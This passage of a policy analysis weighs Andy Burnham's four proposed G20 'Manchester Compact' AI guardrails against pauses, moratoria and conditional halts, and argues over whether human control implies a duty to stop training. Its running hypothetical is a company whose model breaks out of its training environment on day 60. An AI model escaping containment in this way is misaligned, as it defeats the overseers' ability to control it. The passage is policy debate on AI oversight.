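Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI with four guardrails. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The second requires developers to disclose the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. The third lets independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and Burnham told MPs that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". The fourth is meant to make AI a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from "bad actors".

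The table compares these with the five measures defined at the start, from a pause to a conditional halt, and applies them to the imagined company whose model breaks out on day 60.

| Guardrail | Closest of the five measures | What it would take to get there | Effect on the imagined run as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Conditional halt | A test of control, and a duty to stop if a model fails it | Somebody can step in on day 60, but the run may continue |
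| Openness about risks | None | Nothing in it limits development | The government soon hears about the breakout |
| Independent checks | Conditional halt | A power for the experts to stop the run | Experts inside the company may see the breakout themselves |
| A force for good | None, though it might restrict some releases | A rule on who may have which models | The company may be unable to publish the finished model's weights |

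None of the four guardrails is a pause or a compute cap, because none specifies a date or a number of computing operations. They are not a moratorium either, because the signatories would not have to stop anything. The control guardrail could become a ban on superintelligence if countries agreed that nobody could ever control such a system, but Burnham has not suggested that.

Openness and independent checks would still make all five measures easier to enforce, because officials would know more about training runs and accidents. The Seoul commitments already included public reporting and some outside involvement in assessing risk. Inspectors working inside a laboratory would go well beyond that, and might also see the models that companies use internally for months before release, which a rule applying only at release would miss.

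The fourth guardrail could restrict open-weight models. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate on getting models into "the hands of good actors". A developer that publishes a model's weights can't control who downloads them, so a strict version of this guardrail would prohibit the open release of any model that could do serious harm. Narayan had named open distribution as a reason Britain could not act alone. The government has not said whether the Compact should restrict open distribution.

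### Whether keeping control means stopping

Suppose a developer cannot show that people will be able to control the model it is training. Burnham has not said whether his principle requires it to stop. An argument that it does would go like this:

1. Humans must always retain control over AI systems.
2. A developer should therefore build a system only if it can show that humans will be able to control it.
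3. No reliable evidence shows that current techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.
4. Developers should therefore not build substantially more capable systems until there is such evidence.

Burnham stated the first premise, and AISI supplied the third in a letter he asked it to publish. The conclusion amounts to a moratorium if states agree to it. The government can avoid this conclusion only by rejecting the second premise, which turns a principle about human control into a duty on developers to prove that control.

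The word "always" supports that move. If developers are allowed to risk losing control, humans will keep it only when the developers are lucky. Nobody can count on correcting a mistake afterwards, because a loss of control might be irreversible and AISI expects clear warning to come late. Governments already put the burden of proof on drug companies, which need permission even to begin testing a medicine on people.

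Burnham's wording also allows a milder reading, in which the principle is about supervising AI systems rather than deciding whether to build them. On that reading, people retain control if they watch a system closely, can switch it off and do so when necessary, and the right response to AISI's letter is to spend more on monitoring and research. Researchers may also need to build more capable models to learn how to control them. If so, nobody could produce the evidence that the second premise requires without first breaking the rule. Supporters of a halt could reply that researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models, since AISI says nobody can yet ensure that they behave as intended.

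But that last point is also a problem for the strict argument. If developers had to prove complete control, they could not sell today's chatbots either. Hardly anyone wants that, because a chatbot that sometimes ignores its instructions is usually just a nuisance. The proof required should depend on how much harm the system could do. A developer might need little evidence for a model that summarises documents and a great deal for one that can break into hospital networks.

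With that change, the argument supports a conditional halt rather than a moratorium on every more capable model. Somebody would have to set a threshold of dangerous ability, and a company whose model crossed it would have to stop until it had convincing evidence of control. If the company could continue without that evidence, the word "always" would seem to add nothing.

After the breakout on day 60, the imagined company's engineers disconnect the model, build a stronger environment and resume training the next morning. They can say that humans stepped in and kept control. An inspector could object that the engineers had not foreseen the first breakout and had no good reason to expect the new environment to hold. If the Compact contains only the November wording, both could cite it in support of their position.

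The milder interpretation better fits what Burnham intended. He called his principles the start of a conversation and stressed AI's benefits, and the government had refused Sobel's bill less than three months earlier. Still, his principle on human control implies a stronger policy than the one he has.

### The responses to calls for control

Advocates of restraint had already explained why a statement about control would not satisfy them. In September, a group of heads of state and government issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which appears to be the Finnish-led declaration that Britain had not signed. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, responded in a statement, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), that people must press AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

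That is narrower than the six-month pause his institute requested in 2023. The imagined company could start its training run on 1 March as long as people, rather than AI agents, did enough of the design work. Any such limit must define how much human work is enough. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, addresses this problem of separating routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement. The Manchester Compact's members would have to solve it too if they wanted to stop AI from building AI without human control.

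Amodei, the head of a leading AI laboratory, takes a position between Brakel's and Burnham's. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he opposed a general pause but proposed that a company with a much stronger model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. In his example, a company finishes training a model at the end of May as planned, then waits until late July or August to use it in its research. Amodei also wanted governments to have the power to block risky training. These limits were more specific than those Burnham had proposed.

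The firmest opposition to limits came from Washington. Trump had called talk of AI risks a hoax and feared that controlling the pace of American laboratories would help China. According to Ahmed, the White House had told G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules. G20 agreements are not binding, and they require consensus, so Britain cannot add a moratorium to the Compact if the United States objects. This may be why Burnham borrowed Trump's word "guardrails" and told MPs it was important that "we are all talking the same language".

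Burnham nevertheless has a forum that includes both the United States and China, which earlier British governments said was missing. A limit agreed at the G20 would address the objection that a pause would only let rivals pull ahead. Restore Britain has called for an international pause, and Britain's G20 presidency would let Burnham at least ask the other members on what terms they would accept one, without promising to support it himself.

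### From Miami to Manchester

In early December ministers were still mainly preparing the country to withstand attacks. On 2 December, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). The government planned to publish a National Cyber Action Plan a week later. The November Budget had provided £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review.

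The next scheduled occasion to discuss any limit on development was the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where the United States would hand the presidency to Britain. The Prime Minister's Office promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the summit for members to discuss. It also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and asked AI companies to let the institute evaluate their models, though companies could still refuse.

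Burnham will host the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027. He admitted that the world could not wait that long to act, and Barker thought his timetable could "shift dramatically". AISI found in the spring that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every five months. If that continues, models will be completing tasks more than four times as long by the time the leaders meet.
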